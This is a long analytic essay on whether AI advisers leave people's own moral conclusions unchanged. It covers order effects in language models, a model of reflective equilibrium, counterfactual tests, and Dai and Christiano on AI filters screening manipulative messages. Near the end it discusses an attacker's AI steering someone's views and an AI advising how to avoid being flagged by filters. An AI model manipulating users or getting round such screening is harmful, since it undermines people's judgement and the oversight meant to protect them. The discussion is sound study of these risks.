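The order of the reasons shifted recommendations in a consistent direction only when they came in separate messages; the later reason then had more influence. In the study's statistical model, moving the reason in favour from first to second place multiplied the odds of a more favourable recommendation by about 1.5 to 1.7. When both reasons were in one message, the factor was 1.02 to 1.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

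List mentions a rule called "priority to the present", under which the reasoner accepts the new claim and revises the old ones. This is the reverse of what happened with the philosophers, whose first judgement influenced their second. A councillor who followed the rule would react to the fast program in the opposite way, because the estimate would now come before the visit to the wood instead of after it, and so would have less influence. Predicting the effect of a change of order therefore requires knowing how the particular reasoner deals with conflicts.

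These are differences in final answers, after the model has received every consideration, unlike most of the trolley results. But the flip rates probably overstate the effect of order, because the researchers ran each conversation only once, and a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions even with randomness turned down as far as possible. Some of the 13–22% may therefore be cases in which asking again in the same order would have changed the verdict. The consistent preference for the later reason is better evidence of an order effect, because random variation would not favour one direction.

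The scoring adds some uncertainty too. In a sample of 50 responses per model, the judge's score exactly matched the human raters' in 86% of cases, while the raters matched each other in 94%. The conversations followed a fixed script of at most five turns, so they can't show whether the effect of order fades or grows in a long deliberation. All four models also have more capable successors.

Other experiments confirm that the format of a conversation matters. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, models chose between two patients at random in 83% of cases when the questions formed one conversation, but in 64% when each question stood alone. The study's main findings held in both formats. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across four models, the way researchers asked for a verdict caused more reversals than anything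 else they varied. It is still unsettled whether models are more sensitive to such details than people are, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026).

### Removing order effects

The program can easily solve the councillor's problem by holding back its estimate until the councillor has finished investigating the wood. The claims then arrive in their original order, and the decision still takes two weeks instead of six. The delay adds no time, because the councillor would have spent those two weeks on the wood anyway. But someone has to know what the unaided order would have been, and there may be no reason to prefer that order. The other possible solutions are meant to make the order irrelevant.

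One approach is to withhold judgement until every consideration has arrived. The councillor would then see all three claims together, notice the conflict and drop whichever seemed weakest, so the order would make no difference, provided it had not already affected how strong each claim seemed. Order has very little effect within a single message, which gives this approach some support.

Withholding judgement places heavy demands on memory. The reasoner has to remember every consideration without reducing any of them to a provisional verdict, and then work out which ones can be true together. There are 2^n ways to keep some of n claims and drop the rest, which is over a million for 20 claims and over a billion for 30. Someone who can't manage this may deal with the claims in batches, but then the order of the batches can affect the conclusion. The reasoner may also never reach a point where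 they have heard every consideration, because someone reflecting on how to live, unlike a juror at a trial, can always come across another argument.

Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, allows the reasoner to form a provisional view at every stage. After learning A and B, the reasoner's probability for a hypothesis H is

P(H | A and B) = P(H and A and B) / P(A and B),

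and "A and B" means the same as "B and A". For example, suppose H starts at even odds, one piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4 and another halves them. The result is odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%, in either order.

A Bayesian reasoner could not have started with the councillor's opinions. At most two of the three claims are true, so their probabilities add up to at most 2 and cannot all be above two thirds. The rule therefore avoids the order effect partly by requiring the reasoner to have already resolved the conflict, which someone who has not noticed it cannot do.

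The rule also requires a lot of memory. To handle every possible connection between 20 yes-or-no considerations and one hypothesis, a reasoner needs 2^21 − 1 probabilities, or about two million. If the considerations are independent once the truth of the hypothesis is known, 41 numbers are enough. But if two arguments overlap, a reasoner who assumes independence will count the same point twice and reach the same wrong answer in every order.

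Taking shortcuts with memory can bring order effects back. Suppose a reasoner can record confidence only up to odds of 4 to 1 in either direction. The reasoner starts at even odds and receives one piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 8 and another that divides them by 8, which should cancel out. But if the favourable evidence comes first, the reasoner records odds of 4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, and the second piece reduces them to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. In the opposite order, the probability ends at 67%. The later evidence has more influence, as it did in Tennant and colleagues' experiment. They suggest a related explanation, that models may fail to keep track of the state of a conversation.

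Conditioning also assumes that the reasoner becomes certain of each piece of evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for uncertain evidence, under which the order can matter. If one glance out of the window sets someone's probability of rain at 70% and another sets it at 40%, they end at whichever figure came second. Moral intuitions are rarely certain, so a reasoner who treats them as evidence may also reach different conclusions depending on their order.

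The remaining option is to try several orders and see whether the answer changes. Ten considerations can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so the reasoner can try only a sample. If a fifth of the orders lead to a different answer, ten randomly chosen orders will include at least one of them about 89% of the time.

Trying the considerations in different orders takes little memory within each run, but every run has to start afresh. A person who has already reached a conclusion can't easily forget it before trying the next order, so the first order may influence all the later runs. Several people could each try one order, but they may disagree for other reasons. Models can begin a new conversation for each order, though this requires more computation.

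In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used this method to train a small language model to argue about moral dilemmas. The model judged each pair of its own arguments twice, once in each order, and a pair counted as a tie if the two judgements disagreed. Before training, the model failed to choose a consistent winner in 33.5% of pairs from a separate collection of arguments. A larger model failed in 10.7%.

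After training, reversing the options in ambiguous moral scenarios changed the small model's verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its moral judgement did not improve. It became more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. An adviser who always says "no" has no order effects, so an answer that stays the same in every order may still be poor. If the answers differ, trying more orders can show how often each one comes up, but not which one to accept.

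## When more than one conclusion is stable

Fixing the order of considerations does not guarantee a single conclusion. A reasoner may find two answers equally good, or may hold conflicting values without a settled view of which matters more. The same reasoner, working unaided, could then start twice from the same opinions, consider the same arguments in the same order and still reach different conclusions.

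According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls, the political philosopher who coined the term "reflective equilibrium", acknowledged that even one person may not have a unique equilibrium but set the question aside. A computer model now shows how several equilibria can arise and how often they do in simple cases.

### A model of reflective equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a short list of sentences and a set of valid arguments that connect them. The reasoner's *commitments* are the sentences they currently accept or reject. The reasoner also has a *theory*, a consistent set of principles from the same list, which is meant to systematise the commitments. Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

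score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness,

where the weights a, s and f add up to 1. The three components work as follows:

- Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs one point, and each implication that the reasoner has not accepted costs 0.3. With d points on a topic of N sentences, account is 1 − (d/N)².
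- Systematicity rewards theories that imply a lot from a few principles. It is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
- Faithfulness measures how many of the initial commitments survive. Each one that the reasoner has dropped or now denies costs a point, and the formula is the same as for account. New commitments cost nothing.

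The reasoner chooses the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and so on until neither changes. The score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always stops. The result is a *full equilibrium* if no other combination scores higher and the commitments are exactly what the theory implies.

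The philosopher Andreas Freivogel illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save five workmen.
4. One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

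The reasoner begins by accepting sentences 1, 2 and 3. Sentence 4 implies 1 and 3 but contradicts 2. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the best theory is sentence 4 alone. The reasoner then accepts sentence 4 and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley after all. This is a full equilibrium, with a score of

0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × (1 − (1/4)²) ≈ 0.994.

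The reasoner could instead have kept all three judgements, treated them as three separate principles and rejected sentence 4. That would have scored

0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × (1 − (2/4)²) + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.913.

Keeping all three judgements scores higher whenever faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. With weights of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, for example, the same reasoner would end up rejecting the principle and letting the bystander divert the trolley.

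Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to set the weights, which might be part of the method, vary with the topic or be up to the reasoner. Many people have presumably never decided how much weight to give a neat principle compared with a firm judgement about a particular case. If no fact about them determines this weighting, there is also no fact about which of the two equilibria is theirs.

### Ties

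Even with fixed weights, two equilibria can have exactly the same score. Beisbart and colleagues give an abstract case with seven sentences, and the following story has the same logical structure. A manager who has to share out a bonus fund starts with five opinions:

- Ann, who needs the money but did no extra work, should get a bonus.
- Ben, who did extra work but doesn't need the money, should get one.
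- Cal, who did extra work and needs the money, should get one.
- The manager should ask the staff about their circumstances.
- The manager should record everyone's hours.

The manager considers two principles. One gives bonuses to everyone in need and nobody else, which requires asking about circumstances. The other gives them to everyone who did extra work and nobody else, which requires recording hours. Each principle supports three of the opinions, contradicts one and leaves one open. With the weights Beisbart and colleagues use here (0.35, 0.55 and 0.10), both lead to a full equilibrium with a score of about 0.992.

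The model breaks such ties at random. In the reported run, the first theory combines one principle with the opinion it leaves open. In the story, this means rewarding extra work and also asking about circumstances. Rewarding need and also recording hours would have scored the same. The reasoner then drops the additional opinion, because a single misfit counts against a position less than a second principle does. Ben gets a bonus and Ann does not. If the random choice had gone the other way, Ann would have got the bonus instead. Further thought would not change either result.

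If the manager had started out thinking that Ben should *not* get a bonus, the tie would have disappeared and the principle of need would have won. Real people also hold some opinions more strongly than others, a difference the model leaves out, so exact ties may be rare. But when two answers are nearly tied, the outcome may depend on something the manager would not count as a reason, such as having just had a pleasant chat with Ann.

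### How often the model reaches one conclusion

In 2023 Freivogel tested the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each about seven sentences, with two random starting points per set. The model considers every sentence at each step, so one starting point can lead to several endpoints only because of ties.

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points tested | 26,000 | |
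| Starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 | 52% of those tested |
| Starting points that led to exactly one | 10,440 | 77% of those that led to any |
| Pairs in which both starting points led to exactly one | 2,444 | |
| Pairs that led to the same one | 648 | 27% of those pairs |

In the remaining 23% of the cases that led to a full equilibrium, the reasoner could have reached more than one.

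Reflection increased agreement between different starting points. Freivogel counts two sets of commitments as compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. By this measure, 7% of pairs were compatible before reflection and 31% after. Part of the increase came from reasoners removing their own contradictions, because a set that contradicts itself is not compatible with any other. But reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible, because any theory that covered both sets of opinions was clumsy and each reasoner chose a neater one.

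Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. Reflection therefore ruled out most positions. Yet in all 30 sets, every sentence was part of some equilibrium and its negation was part of another.

Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon also accepts that two conflicting views may be equally justified. Accepting this defends reflective equilibrium as a method, but it doesn't help the counterfactual test, which needs a single answer to compare with the aid's.

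The percentages come from random sets of seven sentences, which don't resemble anyone's opinions, so they are not estimates for people. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) found in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* that the model's behaviour depends heavily on the number of sentences and the weights. Freivogel expects more ties in realistic cases, and mentions one application of the method with more than a hundred elements.

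### Three readings of the test

Suppose a retired teacher is deciding which cause to leave their savings to. Left alone, they would settle on medical research with a probability of 60%, a nature reserve with 30% and the local theatre with 10%. An aid could count as neutral in any of these senses:

- *Some endpoint*: the aid's answer matches at least one endpoint that the teacher could have reached.
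- *Every endpoint*: the aid's answer matches all the endpoints that the teacher could have reached.
- *Same chances*: the teacher is as likely to reach each endpoint with the aid as without it.

All three are equivalent when there is only one endpoint, but here they differ. An aid that leads the teacher to name a single cause cannot match every endpoint. An aid can match all three endpoints on a vaguer question, such as whether to leave the money to a good cause or to a rich nephew, because the endpoints agree on that.

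The some-endpoint reading is much easier to satisfy. An adviser can always persuade people like the teacher to choose the theatre and still pass, because the teacher might have chosen it unaided. But the adviser has turned a one-in-ten chance into a certainty. Whoever controls such an aid can steer the user to any stable conclusion the user might have reached unaided.

The same-chances reading detects this. A standard measure of how far an aid changes the chances is the *total variation distance*. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i without the aid and qᵢ is its probability with the aid, the distance is

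½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + ...).

For the adviser who always recommends the theatre, it is

½ × (|0.6 − 0| + |0.3 − 0| + |0.1 − 1|) = 0.9.

The distance is also the largest change that the aid makes to the probability of any answer or group of answers. In this case, the probability of choosing the theatre rises by 0.9. The table compares several aids, assuming that the teacher always follows their advice:

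| What the aid recommends | Matches some endpoint? | Keeps the same chances? | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the theatre | Yes | No | 0.9 |
| Always medical research | Yes | No | 0.4 |
| Each of the three causes with equal probability | Yes | No | 0.27 |
| The three causes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Always a golf club, which the teacher would never choose unaided | No | No | 1 |

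The same-chances reading also gives a sensible result for the switched-off calculator, which passes because it doesn't change the probability of any answer. Under the every-endpoint reading, the calculator fails whenever its owner could have reached more than one conclusion.

### The objection about luck

Under the same-chances reading, an aid has to preserve the effects of luck. If the teacher's choice would have depended on which friend happened to ring that week, it seems odd to require an adviser to reproduce that effect. Hardly anyone would want an adviser who secretly picked a cause with a random number generator, yet that adviser would pass if the generator gave each cause the same chance it would have had without the adviser.

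Preserving the chances does not even preserve most people's answers. Suppose a hundred people are in the teacher's position, and each has a definite answer that they would have reached unaided. An adviser who draws at random with the right probabilities will match the person's own answer with probability

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46,

or in about 46 cases. An adviser who always recommends medical research will match it in about 60. The adviser with a total variation distance of zero therefore changes more people's conclusions than the one with a distance of 0.4.

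Which adviser interferes less depends on what the percentages mean. If the teacher's answer is already determined and the percentages only reflect an observer's ignorance of it, the aid should try to match that answer, and recommending medical research is the better guess. If the outcome is a matter of chance, there is no particular answer the teacher would have reached, so an aid can preserve only the chances of each answer.

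The same-chances reading is easier to defend when an aid has many users. If a million people like the teacher each decide alone, about 600,000 will choose medical research, 300,000 the nature reserve and 100,000 the theatre. If they all follow an adviser who recommends the most common answer, all of them will choose medical research. Each person receives a reasonable recommendation, but the reserve and the theatre lose all their support. Someone can object to giving one adviser that much power without caring about preserving luck in a single decision.

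### Choosing among possible selves

The reasoner could choose among the endpoints instead of leaving the outcome to luck. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) considers the view that what people should do depends on what a fully informed and consistent version of them would want. Horne's example is Greenie, who values health, relationships and interesting work, and especially wants to protect the environment. Ideal versions of Greenie might include a conservationist, a marine biologist and a banker who invests in green technology. They might also include a violent eco-terrorist who finds that life meaningful and enjoys the company of other eco-terrorists.

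One way to choose is to follow the ideal self most like the present Greenie. Horne rejects this because several ideal selves may be equally close, and because the reason for consulting one was that the present Greenie may be mistaken. Horne also sees each ideal self as equally a version of Greenie.

Another option is to hold a vote among the ideal selves, but the result may depend on the voting rule. Suppose the teacher has a hundred possible future selves, who rank the causes as follows:

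| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Medical research | Nature reserve | Theatre |
| 30 | Nature reserve | Theatre | Medical research |
| 10 | Theatre | Nature reserve | Medical research |

If only first choices count, medical research wins. A Borda count, one of the methods Horne discusses, gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. The nature reserve then wins with 130 points, against 120 for medical research and 50 for the theatre. Carlsmith points out that trying to solve this by using the best voting procedure is circular, since people who disagree about which procedure is best can't settle that by voting in the best way.

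Horne thinks some voting rule would probably overcome the technical problems, but doubts that people could work out the result or would feel moved by it. Horne prefers to leave the choice to the actual person, so Greenie should take the advice of the ideal self they would choose to become if they could see all the candidates. Greenie might even choose the eco-terrorist. This solution works only if Greenie would make a definite choice, since otherwise the problem returns.

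An adviser could apply this idea by describing the three causes and the outlook behind each, then letting the teacher decide. Most people would probably prefer this to a random recommendation, but it may change the teacher's chances of choosing each cause. Unaided, the teacher might develop only one of these outlooks fully and never compare it with the others. Suppose the comparison makes them 80% likely to choose the nature reserve and 10% likely to choose each of the other causes. The total variation distance is then 0.5, so this adviser, who recommends nothing, changes the chances more than the adviser who always recommends medical research.

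### Conclusions that endorse themselves

All three readings depend on which processes count as unaided runs. Carlsmith argues that a way of reflecting is not right merely because the reasoner would approve of it after using it, since that condition is too easy to satisfy. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it led them to what they now consider most important. If every conclusion whose holder would approve of how they reached it counts as a possible endpoint, an aid can pass the some-endpoint reading with almost any answer.

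Christiano's oracle scheme has a similar problem, because its equation, J = R[J], requires only that the person's answers match the oracle's. Suppose someone asks whether the oracle is trustworthy and believes the reply. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, so does the person, so every value of q from 0 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes") satisfies the equation.

The same issue came up in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano's simpler version with Hugh and the machine. One reader suggested that the definition probably has many solutions, including a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into repeating it. Christiano agreed that there may be a whole class of solutions. He added that if one of them is bad, someone has to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method finding the right one by itself.

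There is only one solution if each question leads to simpler ones and the chain always ends in questions that Hugh can answer alone. Those last answers do not depend on the machine, and they determine the answers at each level above them, up to the original question, provided that Hugh always responds to the same information in the same way. Adding up a long column of numbers works like this, because Hugh can keep splitting the column in half until each piece is a single number. Questions about values may instead be circular. How much someone should value loyalty may depend on how much their friends matter to them, which may depend on how much they value loyalty.

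### Whether reflection converges

None of this would matter if careful reflection always led to the same place. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that the details of how someone reflects make little difference as long as they avoid obvious mistakes. Even if the details matter, the possible results may have a lot in common. For example, he doubts that many idealised versions of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so an aid that advises against devoting one's life to eating bricks would come close to passing the test even on the every-endpoint reading. But he also thinks that different routes may lead people to very different values, and that full information would not by itself resolve conflicts between them.

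In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more doubtful that most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good, and act on it. People already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute much of this agreement to the usefulness of these things for almost any purpose. With advanced technology, people could pursue their ultimate aims much more directly. Someone who values pleasure might want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which would seem nearly worthless to someone who values the fulfilment of varied desires.

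Moral reflection has been compared to walking. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. This comparison assumes that nothing pulls them towards a common point. If both people take one-metre steps in random directions, their typical distance apart after n steps is √(2n) metres, which is 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. But if they also move 1% of the way back to a common point before each step, their typical distance apart never exceeds about 10 metres, however long they walk.

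The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anything provides such a pull. Moral facts might, if good reasoning could discover them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that convergence is more likely if such facts exist, but they think the truth might seem so alien that people would not act on it. This is a smaller problem for the counterfactual test, which compares conclusions rather than actions.

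If there are no such facts, they see little reason to expect convergence, because too many questions remain open. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are most pleasant and what kinds of minds produce them most efficiently. Reflection also raises open questions, such as how much weight to give simplicity compared with intuition, and how far to move from one's original views. These two questions correspond closely to the weights for systematicity and faithfulness in the model of reflective equilibrium.

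However, the test requires agreement only between the different ways one reasoner's thinking could go, which is easier than agreement between everyone. In Freivogel's simulations, 77% of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium led to only one such equilibrium, while 27% of the pairs agreed with each other. Doubts that humanity would converge are therefore weaker grounds for doubting that a particular person would.

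*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes eventually leaving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics, once there is strong evidence that they are safe and good at philosophy. The systems should find and follow the moral facts if there are any, and otherwise seek a compromise between the views that people would reach after reflection. In the author's example, half of all people end up as totalists, who want as much total wellbeing as possible. Another 30% think there is no moral reason to create additional happy people, and 20% think creating someone is good only if their wellbeing would exceed a certain level. The AI systems would then act like a parliament in which each view holds seats in proportion to the number of people who reach it.

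Such a compromise may match no one's endpoint. For example, an adviser could suggest that the retired teacher divide their savings between the three causes in the ratio 60:30:10. If every unaided run would have ended with the teacher leaving everything to one cause, this advice fails all three readings, and its total variation distance is 1, the same as for the golf club. Yet it gives each possible version of the teacher part of what they would have wanted. Total variation distance doesn't measure how similar two different answers are, so a fair compromise can score as badly as an irrelevant suggestion.

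Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring the leading AI systems to agree on a plan before they receive power, to reduce the risk that a company or government will use such a system to promote its own interests. This would help if the systems' makers have different aims. But systems trained on similar material may agree because they share a bias. And if several conclusions are stable, the systems' agreement on one doesn't show that people would have reached the same one.

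Bentham's Bulldog also responds to the worry that people might dislike the conclusions. Someone about to drink a liquid they would refuse if they knew it was poisoned has a reason not to drink it. The author argues that people likewise have a reason to pursue what they would want after further reflection. The argument is convincing about the poison because practically every better-informed version of the drinker would refuse it. But the teacher's better-informed selves want three different causes, so the same argument gives the teacher a reason to choose each one.

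Some people would still bet on convergence because they think they have nothing to lose. If reflection leads everyone to the same conclusion, those who rely on it will reach that conclusion, and if it doesn't, no outcome is better than any other. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this is true only for people whose values are still largely undecided. A teacher who has loved the local theatre for forty years would lose something by giving up that commitment for the result of a process that could just as easily have ended somewhere else.

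## Finding out what the unaided reasoner would have concluded

Suppose the retired teacher takes an adviser's suggestion and leaves everything to medical research. To apply the counterfactual test, someone has to say what the teacher would have chosen alone. That deliberation never happened, so it can't be observed, and there may be no fact about how it would have ended.

### Whether there is a fact to find

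Philosophers usually explain "would have" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), the most popular account is that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in all the closest worlds in which A happens. David Lewis, who developed the account around the same time as Robert Stalnaker, measured closeness by similarity to the actual world.

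But two worlds may be equally close. The standard example, from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, concerns the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Shaffer (2016), in *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, compares two replies. Lewis counts both statements as false, because Bizet is French in some of the closest worlds and Verdi is Italian in others. Stalnaker assumed that there is only one closest world, though he admitted that this was an idealisation. When nothing determines which world that is, he counts both statements as indeterminate.

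Now suppose that the worlds in which the unaided teacher chooses medical research and those in which the teacher chooses the nature reserve are equally close. On Lewis's account, it is false that the teacher would have chosen medical research, so the adviser fails the test. An adviser who recommended the reserve would fail too. On Stalnaker's account, it is indeterminate whether either adviser passes. Anyone judging the adviser would therefore have grounds for a finding of "not neutral" under Lewis's account, but not under Stalnaker's.

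The same-chances reading of the test avoids the choice between Lewis and Stalnaker. Most people would say that a fair coin that was never flipped would have had a 50% chance of landing heads if someone had flipped it. They can say this without believing that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails.

Judging what would have happened by overall similarity to the actual world raises another problem. In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine imagined that President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war, so judging by overall similarity, there would have been no war.

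By the same reasoning, almost any aid would pass the counterfactual test. The teacher actually gave the money to medical research, so a world in which the teacher thinks alone and still chooses research is more like ours than one in which the teacher chooses the reserve. Lewis later revised his account to give similar outcomes little or no weight.

Yet some facts should stay the same. Suppose someone declines to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems true, even though the toss was random. So if a friend from the theatre rang the teacher that week for reasons unconnected with the adviser, the imagined week without the adviser should include the call. This removes some of the luck from the comparison, but not the luck in the teacher's own thinking, such as which memory would have come to mind first, because there is no actual event to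 hold fixed.

What would have happened in a counterfactual case also depends on the context in which the question is raised. In another of Quine's examples, if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb or catapults, depending on whether the speaker is discussing his ruthlessness or his knowledge of weapons. Similarly, without this adviser, the teacher might have consulted a different one. That possibility may matter to someone choosing between two advisers, but the counterfactual test concerns what the teacher would have concluded with neither.

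### Questions that the unaided run would change

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope described a mistake now called the conditional fallacy. The mistake is to define something by what would happen under certain conditions while overlooking that those conditions would change it.

Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, illustrates the conditional fallacy with the theory that people have a reason to do whatever they would be motivated to do if they were fully informed and fully rational. Fully informed people have no motive to gather information, so the theory implies that nobody ever has a reason to look anything up.

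The counterfactual test has the same problem if the question is whether to use the aid. Suppose Cole asks a friend on his first Sunday whether to use a factoring program, and the friend says yes. An unaided Cole would eventually find the factors and then say that he didn't need the program. The friend's advice therefore fails the test, although the program's answer passes. The same thing happens with "Have I thought about this for long enough?" and "Do I need a second opinion?", because with enough time the reasoner would gain whatever he was missing when he asked.

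One repair is to treat the later self as an adviser to the earlier one. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to pursue. The later Cole would then advise his earlier self, who has not yet found the factors, and would presumably tell him to use the program.

The later self may recommend something quite different from what it wants for itself. Robertson discusses an example from the philosopher David Sobel of a food that people are glad to have tasted once but never want to taste again. Someone who has tried it would still recommend it to their earlier self.

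This repair requires the later self to remember or understand the earlier self's situation, which becomes harder as the run gets longer. But Robertson suggests that an adviser may not need full information if they can recognise that the other person is ignorant of something. If so, a short run would be enough for a question like Cole's.

The philosopher Crispin Wright suggested a different repair, one of three that *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* considers. Wright would apply the definition only when its conditions actually hold. Under this version of the counterfactual test, if the reasoner actually deliberates alone for long enough, an aid is neutral exactly when its answer matches theirs. No imagined change could affect the question, but the test would not apply to anyone who had used the aid instead of deliberating.

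The fallacy is more serious for people who define the *right* answer as the one that ideal deliberation would produce. Some philosophers define truth this way, as whatever ideally placed reasoners would believe. If there were such reasoners, they would believe the statement "Ideally placed reasoners exist", so the definition implies that they do exist. Alvin Plantinga argued in 1982 that anyone who accepts the definition should therefore believe in God.

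Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, reply that Plantinga's argument assumes one set of ideal conditions is suitable for judging every statement. But they conclude that the definition can't avoid some version of the fallacy without a radical revision of logic.

Proposals to have an AI system act on people's considered judgement face a practical form of this problem. People who had reflected for thousands of years might rightly answer yes to the question "Have we reflected enough to act?" If the system applied that answer today, it would have permission to act before any of that reflection had taken place.

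### Copies and predictions

When there is a fact about what the reasoner would have concluded unaided, a researcher can run an unaided copy of the reasoner for as long as is practical, predict how a longer run would end, or substitute another process whose results they can observe.

A language model can be copied, so a researcher can start the same model many times from the same text, give the aid to half of the copies and compare the answers. If the answers vary, the comparison needs many runs. Suppose the unaided model has a 60% chance of reaching the conclusion. Estimating that chance to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 92 unaided runs, and to within one point about 9,200.

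With people, researchers can only assign some to use the aid and others to work without it. This shows how the aid changes a group's answers, but it can miss changes in individuals. Suppose that 60% of each group choose medical research, 30% the nature reserve and 10% the theatre. The aid may have changed nobody's answer, or it may have moved 40% of the group from research to the other two causes and the 40% who would have chosen those causes to research. In the second case, 80% of the group would have changed their answer without affecting the totals.

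Neither method shows what would happen in a run that is too long to carry out, so someone has to predict it. But a program that predicts the result of a thousand years of thought is itself an opaque aid, because the reasoner can't check that its answer is the one they would have reached unaided. They need to know this to trust the program, and it is the same thing they wanted to know about the original adviser. A second program could check the first, but it would need checking too.

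Testing the program on shorter runs gives some evidence. If it correctly predicts the results of 100 randomly chosen month-long deliberations, a researcher can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar deliberations is below about 3%. But this result is not direct evidence about deliberations lasting a thousand years, which may depend on insights or kinds of drift that never occur within a month. The researcher also has to hide the predictions until each run is over, because people who are told what they will conclude may conclude it for that reason.

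And if the program could be trusted, the original adviser would be unnecessary, because the reasoner could simply ask the program.

### Dai and Christiano on manipulation

Dai and Christiano discussed the related problem of how an AI system could tell whether a message is pushing someone away from the conclusion they would reach by ideal deliberation. Christiano had described a future in which automated systems examine most messages before he reads them. Dai asked how those systems would distinguish an ordinary conversation about morality from one in which an attacker's AI chooses every remark to convert Christiano to a particular doctrine.

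Dai considered a filter that predicts what the real Wei Dai would say and flags anything unusual. But people sometimes change their minds in ways nobody expects. If Dai did, Dai's AI might warn that telling Christiano about the new view would look suspicious and increase the risk of being blocked. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people thought. Bad filters might also prevent people from working together on better ones, because an honest proposal to improve the filters could look like an attack.

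Christiano preferred to examine the effects of a message rather than judge its sender. He thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one most likely to mislead Christiano, an equally capable defender can see that it is likely to do so.

To make this precise, Christiano distinguished three judgements:

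- X is the judgement he would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgement he actually reaches.
- X″ is his AI's best guess at X after it observes X′.

The AI treats X′ as evidence about X, just as someone might treat a thermometer reading as evidence about the temperature. An attacker sends a message to distort X′, hoping to distort X″ as well. Christiano argued that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push X″ in a predictable direction. If the message has a predictable effect on X′, the AI will allow for it and treat X′ as less informative.

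For example, suppose the question is whether to adopt some doctrine, and X is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Without the message, X′ matches X 80% of the time, so a "yes" from Christiano raises the AI's probability that X is "yes" from 50% to 80%. With the message, he says "yes" 95% of the time if X is "yes" and 70% of the time if X is "no". A "yes" now raises the probability only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%,

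while a "no" lowers it to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) ≈ 14%.

He says "yes" 82.5% of the time overall, so the AI's average probability is

0.825 × 0.576 + 0.175 × 0.143 ≈ 0.50,

the same as before the message. The attacker has not shifted the AI's guess towards "yes" on average, but has still done damage. The AI's best guess was right 80% of the time without the message and is now right only 62.5% of the time.

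The correction depends on knowing the 95% and the 70%. Both describe how often Christiano's actual judgement would match the one he would reach through ideal deliberation. He has never reached that judgement, so estimating the percentages requires predicting it, which again raises the problem of checking the predictor. Christiano acknowledged that nobody has a definition of the ideal process. He also thought it might be more accurate to treat ideal deliberation as something people do together, which makes it harder to separate from other people's influence.

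Dai had in mind a subtler attack, a conversation that looks like ordinary philosophy. It might rely on a false claim that neither Christiano nor his AI could recognize as false, because nobody knows in general which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

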